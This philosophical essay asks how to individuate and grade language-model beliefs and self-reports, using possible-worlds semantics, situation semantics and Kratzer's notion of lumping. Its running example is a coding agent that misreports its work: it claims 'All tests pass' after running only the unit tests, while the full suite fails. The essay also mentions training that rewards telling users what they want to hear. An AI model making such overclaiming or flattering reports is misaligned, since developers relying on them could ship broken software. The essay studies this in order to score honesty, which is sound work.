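# Individuating and scoring the beliefs and self-reports of language models

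## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and systems built on such models answer questions, write software and describe their own work. People who want to measure how accurate or honest such a system is usually treat its sentences as expressions of belief and grade them against the facts. To do this, they must decide what counts as one belief, what the belief is about, and whether to grade it alone or as part of a complete picture of the world. Different choices can lead to very different grades for the same text.

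Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a login page that crashes. The agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands. It ends its session by reporting, "I fixed the login bug. I changed auth.py. I added a null check. All tests pass." The fix was the null check, a line of code in auth.py that catches a missing value before the program tries to use it. The agent ran only the unit tests, which exercise small pieces of the program separately. Those pass, but the full test suite has a failure.

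Three people can agree about what happened to the code and still score the report differently, because they disagree about how many beliefs it expresses, what each one is about, or how to score them. A grader who counts sentences, and who takes "all tests" to mean the full suite, finds three true and one false and gives 75%. Another grader counts the first three sentences as one claim because they describe one edit to one file, which makes two claims in total, and gives 50%. A developer who was about to release the software may give the report zero because, taken as a whole, it is false. If "all tests" meant the tests that the agent ran, all three should give full marks.

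### Propositions, worlds and credences

A proposition is what a declarative sentence says, the thing that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions two ways of modelling propositions: as structures composed of concepts, or as sets of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, which settles every question, down to whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. On the second model the proposition that the agent changed auth.py is the set of all worlds in which it did so, and the proposition is true if the actual world belongs to that set. (Some philosophers use sets of situations instead, parts of worlds that leave many questions open.)

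A belief is an attitude to a proposition, and a credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four. A report is what a model states when asked, as distinct from any belief behind it. A self-report is a report about the model's own confidence, reasons, actions or inner states. The agent's first three sentences are therefore self-reports, while "All tests pass" is a report about the code. Elicitation is the prompt and procedure used to obtain a report.

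A model's reports need to be distinguished carefully from its beliefs because of how it produces answers. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score x_k for every token k in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula p_k = exp(x_k/T) / Σ_i exp(x_i/T), where the user sets the number T, the "temperature". The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?", after which the system may draw "David" and then "Fincher". The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same throughout the conversation, and a standard model starts the next conversation with no memory of this one.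 Every probability in this description is assigned to a token rather than to a proposition.

### Three questions that people run together

Asking how many beliefs a model has can be a question about content. Suppose an agent fixed a bug by adding a null check. That it fixed the bug and that it added a null check are different propositions, because it could have fixed the bug another way, but one edit made both true. A grader's grain is how finely they divide beliefs, reports or outcomes into separate items. Neither the number of sentences nor the number of edits is obviously the right grain for content.

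One can also ask what holds the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list the candidates in the literature: the base model, one instance of it (a single run on a single conversation), or something in between, such as the model while it inhabits a particular persona. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours entities tied to the memory of one conversation. The example of the edit to auth.py gives his view some support. Training fixed the weights before the session began, so they could hold a belief that Paris is the capital of France but not one about an edit made this morning. If anything believes that the edit happened, it is the instance, or something else that includes the record of the session.

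A grader also has to decide how many reports to score at once. Suppose the agent gives 0.9 to "all tests pass" and 0.3 to "the unit tests pass". Either number might look reasonable alone, but they are inconsistent if the unit tests are among all the tests, because the whole suite cannot be more likely to pass than a part of it. A grader can see this fault only by looking at both reports together, which is one reason some rules for scoring probabilities score a whole set of credences.

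The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A grader could divide content very finely, attribute the beliefs to a single instance, and still score them as a single unit.

### Whether models have beliefs at all

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that would make its behaviour rational. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's version, on which a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if others can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it acts sensibly on what it believes and wants. The view requires no particular inner mechanism and, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, no consciousness, but it does require a good deal of behaviour. The agent's sentence "All tests pass" fits an agent that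 believes the full suite passes and wants to inform the developer equally as well as one that has no view about the full suite and wants to finish the job. To tell them apart, an interpreter would also have to see whether the agent, on learning that a release depends on the full suite, goes ahead or runs the suite first.

The predictions can succeed to different degrees, so interpretationists have to say how much success is enough for belief. Smolin and Wilder measure this success by testing whether one inferred number predicts a model's answers to many different prompts. They leave open whether interpretationism is the right account of belief. Chalmers likewise uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for states that a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing, whether or not they are beliefs in the full sense.

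Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in a language model. An experimenter can learn which of two things a person finds likelier by offering a dollar on one or the other, but a model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. They had in mind models that only produce text; a coding agent that edits files and runs tests provides more behavioural evidence. Because experimenters can read and alter every internal state of a model, Herrmann and Levinstein look instead for an internal representation of truth, meaning that the model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in working out what to write. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

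- Accuracy: what experimenters decode from the representation should mostly be true on matters where the model ought to know the answer. This condition is easy to satisfy by accident. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal states, to pick out true sentences. Their data contained no negated sentences, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%.
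- Coherence: the decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, or obey the laws of probability, should extend to compound sentences, and should survive rephrasing. Coherence too is weak alone, since a tag for "most Westerners believe this" might pass as easily as a tag for truth.
- Uniformity: the same decoding should work for cities, numbers and job candidates alike. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against this, because Marks and Tegmark found that the internal direction marking truth seems to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.
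- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. An experimenter might push the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and see whether the model now recommends a newspaper for the rain.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there might be no model that meets these conditions, and they think talk of belief would then not be very useful. Under the coherence condition, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" also count as one belief, because they express the same state of affairs. The condition doesn't determine whether "I changed auth.py" and "I added a null check" are one belief or two, because neither sentence rephrases the other.

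Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, add that a state must have truth as its goal to count as a belief, which no probe can check. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike something merely imagined. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states serve that purpose, and a false but convenient picture of the world could serve it too. Such a model would therefore have no beliefs, even if it represents the world. They argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can give the model's states truth as a goal and so make them beliefs. Much then depends on what the training rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same kind of training, in which people rate a model's answers, as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. A rater who cannot run the test suite, for example, may well reward a confident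 "All tests pass".

Sceptics deny different things. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) wrote that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, and that a bare model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein object that this infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth at least some of the time. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that his point was about the proper use of the word "belief", which ordinarily applies to creatures that find things out and adjust what they do. A simple chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full of water. On this account, the word calls for less caution when applied to systems that can retrieve web pages or run code. The coding agent is such a system, since it could have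 run the full test suite and checked the results.

Some sceptics go further and deny that model outputs are meaningful. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rests on the premise that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also treats chatbot output as literally meaningless, though informative.

### Whether anyone can measure a model's credences

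Researchers who test language models routinely write that a model is, for example, 75% confident of an answer. Keeling and Street defend three claims about such statements. Their semantic claim is that researchers mean them literally. Reading "confident" as shorthand for a useful number extracted from the model fits badly with the stated aim of building honest systems, since a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person. Their metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, in the sense of internal states that help to cause what they do, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Probes show that a model's internal states carry information about truth, but desires that happened to correlate with truth would carry it too.

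The epistemic claim is that, even if models do have credences, the usual methods may fail to detect them. The simplest method is to ask the model for its credence, but the number it gives is a single sample, and another sample could have been different. Repeating the question many times and counting the answers deals with that problem, but the count depends on settings that the experimenter chooses. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.75 and "no" with probability 0.25 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the ratio of three to one becomes nine to one, so the same model answers "yes" 90% of the time. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the full distribution, but they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies reveal a credence.

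A third method uses no lottery and takes credences directly from token probabilities. But credences attach to propositions, not tokens. Suppose an agent, asked whether all tests pass, gives probability 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "Sure", 0.20 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words. Its credence is 0.50 if only "Yes" counts, 0.60 if synonyms count, and 0.75 if we also divide by the combined probability of "Yes", "Sure" and "No". Each rule leaves out "Probably", which surely expresses some attitude to the proposition, and rewording the question would change all the numbers again. Hofweber and colleagues need to address this problem because they propose to assign strength of belief from next-token probabilities alone.

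Smolin and Wilder partly defend simply asking models for their credences, on the grounds that a capable model's stated probabilities are fairly good measurements of the number that best predicts its other answers. An interpretationist can take this finding as evidence about the model's credences. Keeling and Street take a credence to be an inner cause, so they would also want to know what in the model produces the pattern.

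### What a score measures if the dispute stays open

We can grade a model's report without settling these questions. An agent's report that "all tests pass" is true or false depending on the results of the full suite, whatever went on inside the agent. If a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of a thousand statements and about 800 of them are true, its figures are calibrated, and a reader can use them to decide how much to rely on the model. Keeling and Street grant that, for this practical purpose, it makes no difference whether the figures reflect credences.

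A score of this kind measures how well a system's reports, under a particular elicitation, match the facts. Those who accept that models have beliefs can also ask whether a report expresses what the model believes, which the score alone does not show. An interpretationist will compare the report with the rest of the model's behaviour, and someone who has found an internal representation of truth will compare it with that. A mismatch in either case suggests that the report does not express what the model believes, whether the report is true or false, so honesty and accuracy need separate scores.

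For the sceptic, the score is more like a test of an instrument. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments, and *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* allows that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from meaningless outputs. But an instrument reading needs an interpretation before anyone can call it right or wrong. If the agent's sentence has no meaning of its own, we must grade the proposition a reader would take from it. A developer about to release the software would take "All tests pass" to be about the full suite.

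## Complete possible worlds and situations as units of belief

A developer and an agent who both know the result of every test can still disagree about whether "All tests pass" is true if they disagree about which tests it refers to. Philosophers and linguists have a similar dispute about belief. Some think a belief is about the whole world, so believing something means ruling out some of the complete ways the world could be. Others think a belief is about a particular part of the world, such as one card game or one run of a test suite. Which view a grader adopts affects when a report counts as true and when two reports count as expressing the same belief.

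### Beliefs as sets of worlds

Most later work on belief reports starts from an account that Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962. *Belief or consequences* (Tancredi and Sharvit, 2022) states this account in terms of sets. B is the set of all possible worlds that fit everything a person believes. The person believes a proposition p if p is true in every world in B, that is, if B is a subset of p. Suppose the coding agent is certain that the unit tests pass and has no opinion about the rest of the suite. The unit tests pass in every world in B, so the agent believes that they pass. The full suite passes in some of these worlds and fails in others, so the agent believes neither that it passes nor that it fails.

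Much of the logic of belief then follows from facts about sets. The conjunction of p and q is the overlap of p and q. If B lies inside the overlap, it lies inside both p and q, so anyone who believes the conjunction believes each part. If p entails q, every world in p is also in q, so anyone who believes p believes q. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* explains that other principles depend on how worlds are related. For example, if at least one world always fits what a person believes, that person never believes both a proposition and its negation.

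We can define credences by giving every world a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The credence in a proposition is then the total probability of the worlds where it is true. Suppose the agent gives 0.5 to the worlds where the full suite passes, 0.4 to those where the unit tests pass but something else fails, and 0.1 to those where a unit test fails. Its credence that the unit tests pass is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and its credence that the full suite passes is 0.5. Such credences automatically obey the laws of probability, so the agent could not rate the full suite more likely to pass than the unit tests.

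David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both model beliefs with possible worlds, but they disagree about beliefs that people would express with "I". In an example of John Perry's, an amnesiac called Lingens is lost in the Stanford library and reads a biography of himself without realising it. When he gets hungry, he knows that he is hungry but not that Lingens is. Lewis concluded that the content of a belief is a set of centred worlds, each a world paired with an individual in it. He allowed for two gods who know every ordinary proposition about their world without knowing which god they are. Stalnaker thinks such gods are impossible, because anyone who is unsure who they are must also be unsure which world is actual.

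The same question could come up for two instances of a model that have read a complete record of both their sessions, if neither can tell which session is its own. On Lewis's view, an instance that reports "I changed auth.py" could be mistaken even if it is right about every ordinary fact. On Stalnaker's view, it would also have to be wrong about some ordinary fact.

### Why all of mathematics becomes one belief

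If a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, then propositions that are true in the same worlds are the same proposition. Mathematical truths are true in every world, so they are all the same proposition, the set of all worlds. Everybody believes this proposition, because the worlds compatible with a person's beliefs are always a subset of that set.

Tancredi and Sharvit imagine a pupil, Mary, who writes in a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. She has never come across the concepts of real and imaginary numbers. Yet i to the power i, where i is the square root of −1, is a real number (about 0.208), so on Hintikka's account Mary believes that it is real. There is no world in which 1 + 4 equals 7, so B, the set of worlds that fit all of Mary's beliefs, is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so on this account Mary believes everything, including that i to the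 power i is imaginary.

Software raises the same problem. Unless a test involves chance, its result follows from the text of the program and the test, and the rules the computer obeys. Suppose an agent has read all the code and has complete and correct beliefs about all three. On the possible-worlds account, it already believes the correct result of every test and has no reason to run any of them. In practice, the agent may not realize that a test will fail until it runs the suite.

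Defenders can treat the account as an idealisation. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* suggests reading "she believes p" as "p follows from what she believes". A scorer who adopts this reading measures what a model is committed to. A model that denies a consequence of its other reports has then made an error, however hard the consequence was to see. The reading does not help with Mary, though, since in classical logic everything follows from inconsistent beliefs. (Another repair divides beliefs into fragments, or ties them to particular questions, so that Mary's bad arithmetic need not infect the rest.)

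Tancredi and Sharvit's own account does not use possible worlds. On this account, someone believes p if a judge could infer p, by a restricted kind of inference, from that person's particular beliefs, with the judge's own beliefs as extra premises where necessary. A judge can infer from Mary's two answers that 2 + 2 = 7. The judge can also infer that 2 + 2 = 5 from her answer that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and the judge's own belief that 1 + 4 = 5. So it is correct to say that Mary believes either of these things, but nothing in her answers leads to a conclusion about imaginary numbers. The drawback is that what Mary believes depends on which inferences the theory permits and on who is judging, so two graders who know different amounts of mathematics could attribute different beliefs to her.

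### Situations as parts of the world

Barwise and Perry (1983), in *Situations and Attitudes*, objected that sets of worlds do not capture what statements are about. If Melanie saw Jim eat an anchovy, it does not follow that she also saw Sarah either eat a pickle or not eat one, since she may not have seen Sarah at all. But the clause about Sarah is true in every world, so adding it to the statement about Jim leaves the set of worlds unchanged. Barwise and Perry thought that knowledge and belief worked the same way, but admitted that a conclusive argument was harder to find there.

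Barwise and Perry proposed to describe limited parts of reality, built from individuals, properties, relations, places and times. Later work in the same tradition calls the basic items of information infons, as Angelika Kratzer explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics*. An infon consists of a relation, the things it relates, and a "yes" or a "no". The coding session supports ⟨⟨ran, agent, unit tests; yes⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨ran, agent, full suite; no⟩⟩. A situation leaves a matter open if it supports neither answer, as the scene Melanie saw leaves open what Sarah did with the pickle. They doubted that there was a largest situation that settled everything.

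*An Investigation of the Lumps of Thought* (Kratzer, 1989) keeps possible worlds and adds their parts, called situations. Each situation is part of exactly one world, and worlds are the largest situations. A proposition is a set of situations and is true in exactly the situations that belong to it. Kratzer defines consistency and logical consequence using only the worlds in each set, which preserves classical logic. Logically equivalent propositions contain the same worlds but can contain different smaller situations. For example, "The unit tests pass" and "The unit tests pass, and the office door is either open or not open" are true in the same worlds. They express different propositions because only the first is true in a situation that consists of the test run alone, which doesn't include the door.

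Adding parts of worlds still does not draw every distinction one might want. Arithmetical facts have no obvious location within a world. If "2 + 2 = 4" and the truth about i to the power i both hold in every situation, they still count as one proposition. Infons can distinguish them because each infon includes a particular relation and particular objects. Kratzer's encyclopedia article finds no consensus about belief reports and leaves open whether situations play any special role in explaining them.

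Situations also cannot just be regions of space and time. If Kratzer is hungry and tired at the same moment, her hunger and tiredness occupy the same region, but they are different facts, so some situation must include the hunger and leave out the tiredness. Similarly, one situation might include the fact that a test passed and leave out the fact that it took forty seconds.

### "All", "not" and larger situations

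Inspecting a small part of the world can show that a proposition is true of the whole if the proposition is persistent, which means that if it is true in a situation, it is also true in every larger situation that contains that one (if s is in p and s is part of s′, then s′ is in p). "The agent added a null check" is persistent, since nothing elsewhere in the world could make it untrue. Kratzer's example "Every tree is laden with wonderful apples" does not seem to be persistent, because it is true of an orchard and false of the town around it.

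Barwise and Perry accept that some statements are not persistent and call them true or false only relative to a situation. Kratzer instead puts the restriction into the proposition. An owner who uses the sentence while selling the orchard expresses the proposition that every tree in that orchard is laden with apples, which stays true however much of the surrounding world one includes. This still leaves open which situations make such a proposition true. Here are four answers that Kratzer considers, applied to "Every test in the suite passes".

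| Reading | When the sentence is true in a situation s | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Non-persistent | Every suite test that s contains passes in s | True of the unit-test run, false of the full suite |
| Radical | s is a whole world, and every suite test passes in it | No mere part of a world can make it true |
| Generic | In any situation that contains s, each suite test passes there or in some still larger situation | True in all the situations of a world or in none, even those without tests |
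| Accidental | s contains every suite test that exists in its world, and each passes in s | Persistent, and true only where all the tests are present |

All four readings are true in the same worlds, so a set of worlds does not distinguish them. For ordinary statements, Kratzer prefers the accidental reading, partly because of lumping, the relation by which one truth can include another. On this reading, the unit-test run is never a situation in which every test in the suite passes, even in a world where the full suite would pass, because the run does not contain all the tests.

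Negation causes a similar problem. Suppose a newspaper is lying on the kitchen table. The sink, considered by itself, contains no newspaper on a table. If "not" only meant that something fails to be true in a given situation, "There isn't a paper lying on a table" would be true of the sink but false of the kitchen. Kratzer requires larger situations and lets the stress in a sentence determine how large. With the stress on "Paris", "Paula isn't registered in Paris" is true only in situations that include every place where Paula is registered. Similarly, a test log with no error messages contains no failing test, but by Kratzer's reasoning only a situation that includes every test could make it true that no test fails.

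### Austin's argument

The case for topic situations begins with J. L. Austin's view of truth, as Barwise and Perry report it. On this view, a speaker refers to an actual situation and says what type it is, and the statement is true if the situation is of that type. Truth therefore depends on both what the speaker says and which situation the speaker refers to.

The next premise is that this situation is often only a small part of the world. Jon Barwise and John Etchemendy illustrate it with two card games. Max is playing with Emily and Sophie, while across town Claire is playing with Dana. Someone watching Max's game mistakes Emily for Claire and says, "Claire has the three of clubs." By coincidence, Claire does have the three of clubs in the other game. The statement would be true if it were about the whole world, but on Austin's view it is about the game the speaker is watching, so it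 is false. Someone who thinks statements are about the whole world could reply that the speaker said something true by luck and was only mistaken about who was at the table. So the example illustrates Austin's view better than it supports it.

Barwise and Perry's example of a sleep laboratory is harder to explain away. An experimenter looks around to check that the assistants who will monitor the sleepers are awake, and says, "No one is asleep. Let's begin." The remark seems plainly true, although people are asleep elsewhere and perhaps in the same room. If it were about the whole world, it would be false, and so would most statements containing "no one", "everyone" or "the".

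The topic can also change while the words stay the same. Suppose a couple cook for a party together, but one of them makes the cheesecake alone. If a guest praises the food and asks who the cook is, the cheesecake maker's answer "I am the cook" is false. If a guest eating the cheesecake asks who made it, the same answer is true.

Kratzer extends the argument from statements to beliefs. If people's assertions are about particular situations, the beliefs they express should be too. A story in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this step. A judge tells his butler that he was close to suicide over his debts when an anonymous rich man offered to pay them, and the butler suspects that the man was Milford. While the butler is away, the judge gets drunk and falls into a ditch, and a stranger saves his life by taking him to hospital. When the butler returns, he hears women wondering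 who saved the judge's life, assumes they mean the debts, and says that he too suspects Milford. The next day, while the village is still discussing the accident, somebody says, "The butler suspects that Milford saved the judge's life."

These are almost the butler's own words, and he does think Milford saved the judge on one occasion. But he suspects nothing about the ditch, so it seems wrong to say this in a conversation about the ditch. Kratzer calls the remark infelicitous, if not outright false, which leaves room for an opponent to call it true but misleading.

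Tense provides separate evidence that speakers keep track of topic situations. Wolfgang Klein gives the example of a witness describing what she noticed when she looked into a room: "There was a book on the table. It was in Russian." The book is presumably still in Russian, but the witness uses the past tense because she is talking about what she saw then. By the same reasoning, "All tests passed" would point to a particular run, while the agent's "All tests pass" suggests the present state of the code.

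"All tests pass" is true of the tests the agent ran and false of the full suite. For Barwise and Perry, the agent's words can have one content that fits the smaller situation and not the larger one. For Kratzer, they express one of two propositions, depending on which tests "all" covers. On both views, something has to determine which tests are meant, and Barwise and Perry hold that there are conventions for this, which a speaker can violate. In the cheesecake case, the guest's question fixed the topic. Similarly, if the developer had asked, "Did the unit tests go through?", "All tests pass" would be a true answer. At the end of a repair job, with a release to follow, the sentence is more naturally understood to be about the full suite.

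If that is right, the agent cannot make its report true by privately having only the unit tests in mind. The report would be false even if the agent's belief about the unit tests were true and it did not intend to deceive. Similarly, the butler could be right about who paid the debts even though the women take his words to be about the ditch.

### Descriptions and events

In *Incomplete Definite Descriptions* (1986), Scott Soames criticised Barwise and Perry's treatment of phrases such as "the cook". One of his counterexamples is "Everyone is asleep and is being monitored by a research assistant." If every phrase in the sentence ranges over the people in a single situation, that situation has to include the assistants, and the sentence then implies that they are asleep too. Kratzer replies that different words in a sentence can draw on different situations. The sentence is about the laboratory,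 while "everyone" ranges over a smaller part of it, such as the patients. Soames recognised that his objection does not apply to theories of this kind.

The reply creates more work for a scorer. Suppose an agent reports, "Every file is in the standard format, and a script has checked it." The script is also a file, and it may not have checked itself. To grade the report, the scorer needs to know both that it is about the repository and which files "every" covers.

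Soames's other objection concerns things that a speaker cannot identify. Two people see a bear cross a road at night, and one says, "The bear might be a grizzly." The speaker means that the bear there, whichever bear it is, could be a grizzly for all the evidence shows. This meaning seems to disappear if the situation only supplies the actual bear. Kratzer answers that "might" brings in other possible situations that the evidence cannot distinguish from the actual sighting. Each contains a single bear, and in some of them it is a grizzly.

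Linguists still disagree about where the missing content comes from. *Why Incomplete Definite Descriptions do not Defeat Russell’s Theory of Descriptions* (Soames, 2005) defends Bertrand Russell's view that a simple sentence about "the F" is true only if exactly one thing is F. It accounts for ordinary uses of "the cook" by separating what a sentence means from what people assert with it. *Incomplete Descriptions and Indistinguishable Participants* (Elbourne) argues that hidden references to situations supply the missing content better than the alternatives do, though this analysis needs loosening when a description fits two participants equally well. On any of these theories, a grader of "All tests pass" must still find out which tests the agent's assertion covers, so the grader does not have to settle the dispute.

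Other critics thought that events could replace situations. Barwise had analysed "Beryl saw Meryl feed the animals" as saying that Beryl saw a situation, but they replied that she could just as well have seen an event, of the sort Donald Davidson had already introduced into semantics. Kratzer now treats events and situations as the same kind of thing, differing in how much they may contain. The event of Ewan swimming contains only the swimming, whereas a situation in which Ewan swims might also include his sister sleeping and his mother harvesting shallots. To find out how long an agent's repair of a page took, a scorer should time the repair event, since a situation in which the agent repairs the page could last all afternoon.

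### Belief reports that keep complete worlds

Soames gave a further argument in 1987 that counts against sets of situations as much as sets of worlds. Stern goes through it step by step in *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*. The ancients called Venus "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening and "Phosphorus" when they saw it in the morning, not knowing that it was the same planet.

1. The ancients believed that "Hesperus" refers to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" refers to Phosphorus.
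2. Hesperus is Phosphorus. If a name contributes only the thing it names, the ancients believed that "Hesperus" refers to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" refers to Hesperus.
3. In every world or situation where that is so, there is something to which both names refer. Adding this as an extra conjunct leaves the set unchanged, so the ancients believed the longer conjunction too.
4. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes its parts. The ancients therefore believed that there is something to which both names refer.

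The conclusion looks false, and Soames blames the assumption that the content of a belief is a set of worlds or situations. He prefers structured propositions, which have parts arranged like the parts of a sentence, so that adding a conjunct always makes a new proposition. Infons closely resemble structured propositions, and Kratzer suggests in her encyclopedia article that the differences mainly concern foundational questions about possibilities and properties. But structured propositions can divide beliefs too finely. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" have different structures, although Herrmann and Levinstein count them as one belief.

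Some philosophers respond by giving up persistence. In exact truthmaker semantics, whatever makes a sentence true must be wholly relevant to it, so a larger situation that includes irrelevant facts does not make it true. A conjunction is then true in a combination of two situations, one for each part, and step 3 fails. Stern objects that if a situation makes a sentence true, a situation with the same information and more should too. Timothy Williamson instead accepts the conclusion that the ancients did believe that both names refer to one thing. He thinks this seems false only because people judge belief reports by a rule of thumb that goes wrong in unusual cases.

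Stern's own proposal keeps propositions as sets of worlds but has an agent believe a proposition under a way of believing, which depends on the context and on the sentence that reports the belief. Each way of believing a has its own relation R_a, which links a world w to the worlds that count as open to the agent at w. The agent believes p under a at w if all of those worlds belong to p. The sentences embedded in steps 1 and 2 express the same proposition, but they may come with different ways of believing, so it does not follow that the ancients believed it under both.

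The same device handles the case of Max, who believes that Goldbach's conjecture is true because a brilliant friend told him so, but doesn't know what the conjecture says. On a common view of truth, saying that the conjecture is true expresses the same proposition as the conjecture itself. Max can believe this proposition under the description "Goldbach's conjecture" without believing it under the sentence that states it in terms of even numbers and primes.

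This flexibility has drawbacks. Stern says little about what a way of believing is, and without further constraints almost no principles of the logic of belief hold. The proposal also does not solve the old problem of necessary truths. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in every world, so on Stern's semantics the ancients believed it under every way of believing, and he has to explain by other means why saying so sounds wrong.

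### What each account asks of a scorer

A scorer who uses complete worlds has to supply any missing restriction before grading, for instance by replacing "all tests" with "all tests in the full suite". After that, the wording makes no difference, so "Every test in the suite passes" and "No test in the suite fails" are one belief, and the scorer should count it once. If the agent gives 0.9 to one sentence and 0.7 to the other, no probability distribution over worlds can produce both numbers.

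A scorer who uses situations should record the topic situation of each report along with its words. Suppose the developer and the agent are looking at the log of one test run, and the agent misreads a name and reports, "The login test timed out." A different test timed out in that run, though the login test had timed out the day before on another machine. A checker who searches every log for support will mark the report as true. On Austin's view the report is false, as the remark about Claire was. A defender of worlds can reach the same verdict by adding "in this run" to the proposition, but only if someone has recorded which run the agent was talking about.

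The accounts also differ over how many beliefs there are. On Kratzer's account, logically equivalent propositions can count as separate beliefs if they are true in different parts of the world. But if probabilities still belong to complete worlds, propositions that are true in the same worlds must have the same probability, so a model should not assign them different credences. A scorer could therefore use situations to count a model's beliefs, and use complete worlds to test whether its credences are coherent.

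Stern's account also requires the scorer to keep the exact question. An agent might not know that auth.py and login.py are two names for the same file. It might then say yes when asked whether auth.py contains a null check, and no when asked about login.py. If a name contributes only what it names, both questions are about the same proposition, and a scorer who uses only worlds will find a contradiction. Stern can say that the agent believes the proposition under one name and disbelieves it under the other. The second answer is still false, but the agent lacks the information that both names belong to one file.

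## Lumping: when two true propositions are one fact

Once propositions can be true in parts of worlds, we can define when two true propositions belong to a single fact. Kratzer introduces the idea with a story about Paula, who painted a still life with apples and bananas one evening in 1905. She left the easel only to make a cup of tea, eat a piece of bread, discard a banana and look for an apple in a particular shade of red. The next day she says that painting the still life was the only thing she did that evening.

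A pedant replies that she must have done something else, such as eat or drink, and Paula has to admit that she exaggerated. A lunatic replies that she also painted apples and bananas, so the still life was not the only thing she did. Paula can reject this objection because painting the apples and bananas was part of painting the still life. In the same way, a person can be alone in a room even though their arms, which are part of them, are in the room too.

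People can make the lunatic's mistake about kinds as well as facts. Noah took dogs, cats and doves into the ark, which makes three kinds of animals. These animals are also mammals and birds, but anyone who adds those two kinds to get five is counting the same animals twice.

### The definition

In Kratzer's terms, "Paula painted a still life" lumps "Paula painted apples". For any propositions p and q and any world w, p lumps q in w exactly when both of these conditions hold:

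1. p is true in w.
2. q is true in every part of w in which p is true. (In symbols: for every situation s, if s ≤ w and s ∈ p, then s ∈ q, where "s ≤ w" means that s is part of w.)

Any part of the actual world in which Paula painted the still life includes her painting the apples, because they are part of the picture. It need not include her making tea in the kitchen. The proposition that she painted the still life therefore lumps the proposition that she painted the apples, but not the proposition that she made tea. So the pedant has a point in counting the tea as something else she did, while the lunatic is wrong to count the apples separately.

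One proposition can lump another without being lumped by it. "Paula painted apples" does not lump "Paula painted a still life", because a part of the evening in which she painted the apples may be too small to include the rest of the picture. If the picture had contained only apples, each proposition would have lumped the other.

This suggests that we can count facts by listing some true propositions, crossing out any that another one lumps, and keeping one from each group that lump each other. If the list contains only the apples and the bananas, the count is two. Adding the still life, which lumps both, reduces the count to one, so a longer list can contain fewer facts. Kratzer does not discuss coding cases, but by the same reasoning, "I fixed the login bug" lumps "I added a null check" in the coding agent's session, because the fix consisted of adding the check.

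### What lumping is not

Lumping and entailment can each occur without the other. "Paula painted a still life" lumps "Paula painted apples" only in worlds where her picture has apples in it. The first proposition doesn't entail the second, since she could have painted fish. "Paula painted a still life" does entail "her neighbour's door was either open or not open", since this is true in every world, but it need not lump it, because the part of the evening she spent at the easel need not include the door.

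Material implication is much too weak a test for whether two true propositions are one fact. A proposition p materially implies q unless p is true and q is false, so any two truths materially imply each other. If that were enough to make them one fact, the still life and the cup of tea would be one fact, along with every other truth.

Two propositions can also share a place and time without being one fact, as in the earlier example of being hungry and tired at the same moment. Kratzer admits that separating the hunger from the tiredness seems "an almost absurd requirement". She tentatively borrows a solution from the philosopher David Armstrong, who distinguishes an individual with all its properties from a "thin" individual without them. One situation can then consist of the thin individual and hunger, and another of the same thin individual and tiredness. But she chose this account of situations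 to fit her prior judgement that these are two facts. The definition may therefore not provide an independent test in a disputed case, because people who disagree about the facts may also disagree about which situations exist.

The first condition, that p is true in w, rules out vacuous cases of lumping. Suppose "Paula painted a portrait" is false in the actual world and in every part of it. Then, whatever q is, no part makes "Paula painted a portrait" true and q not true, so without the first condition it would lump every proposition.

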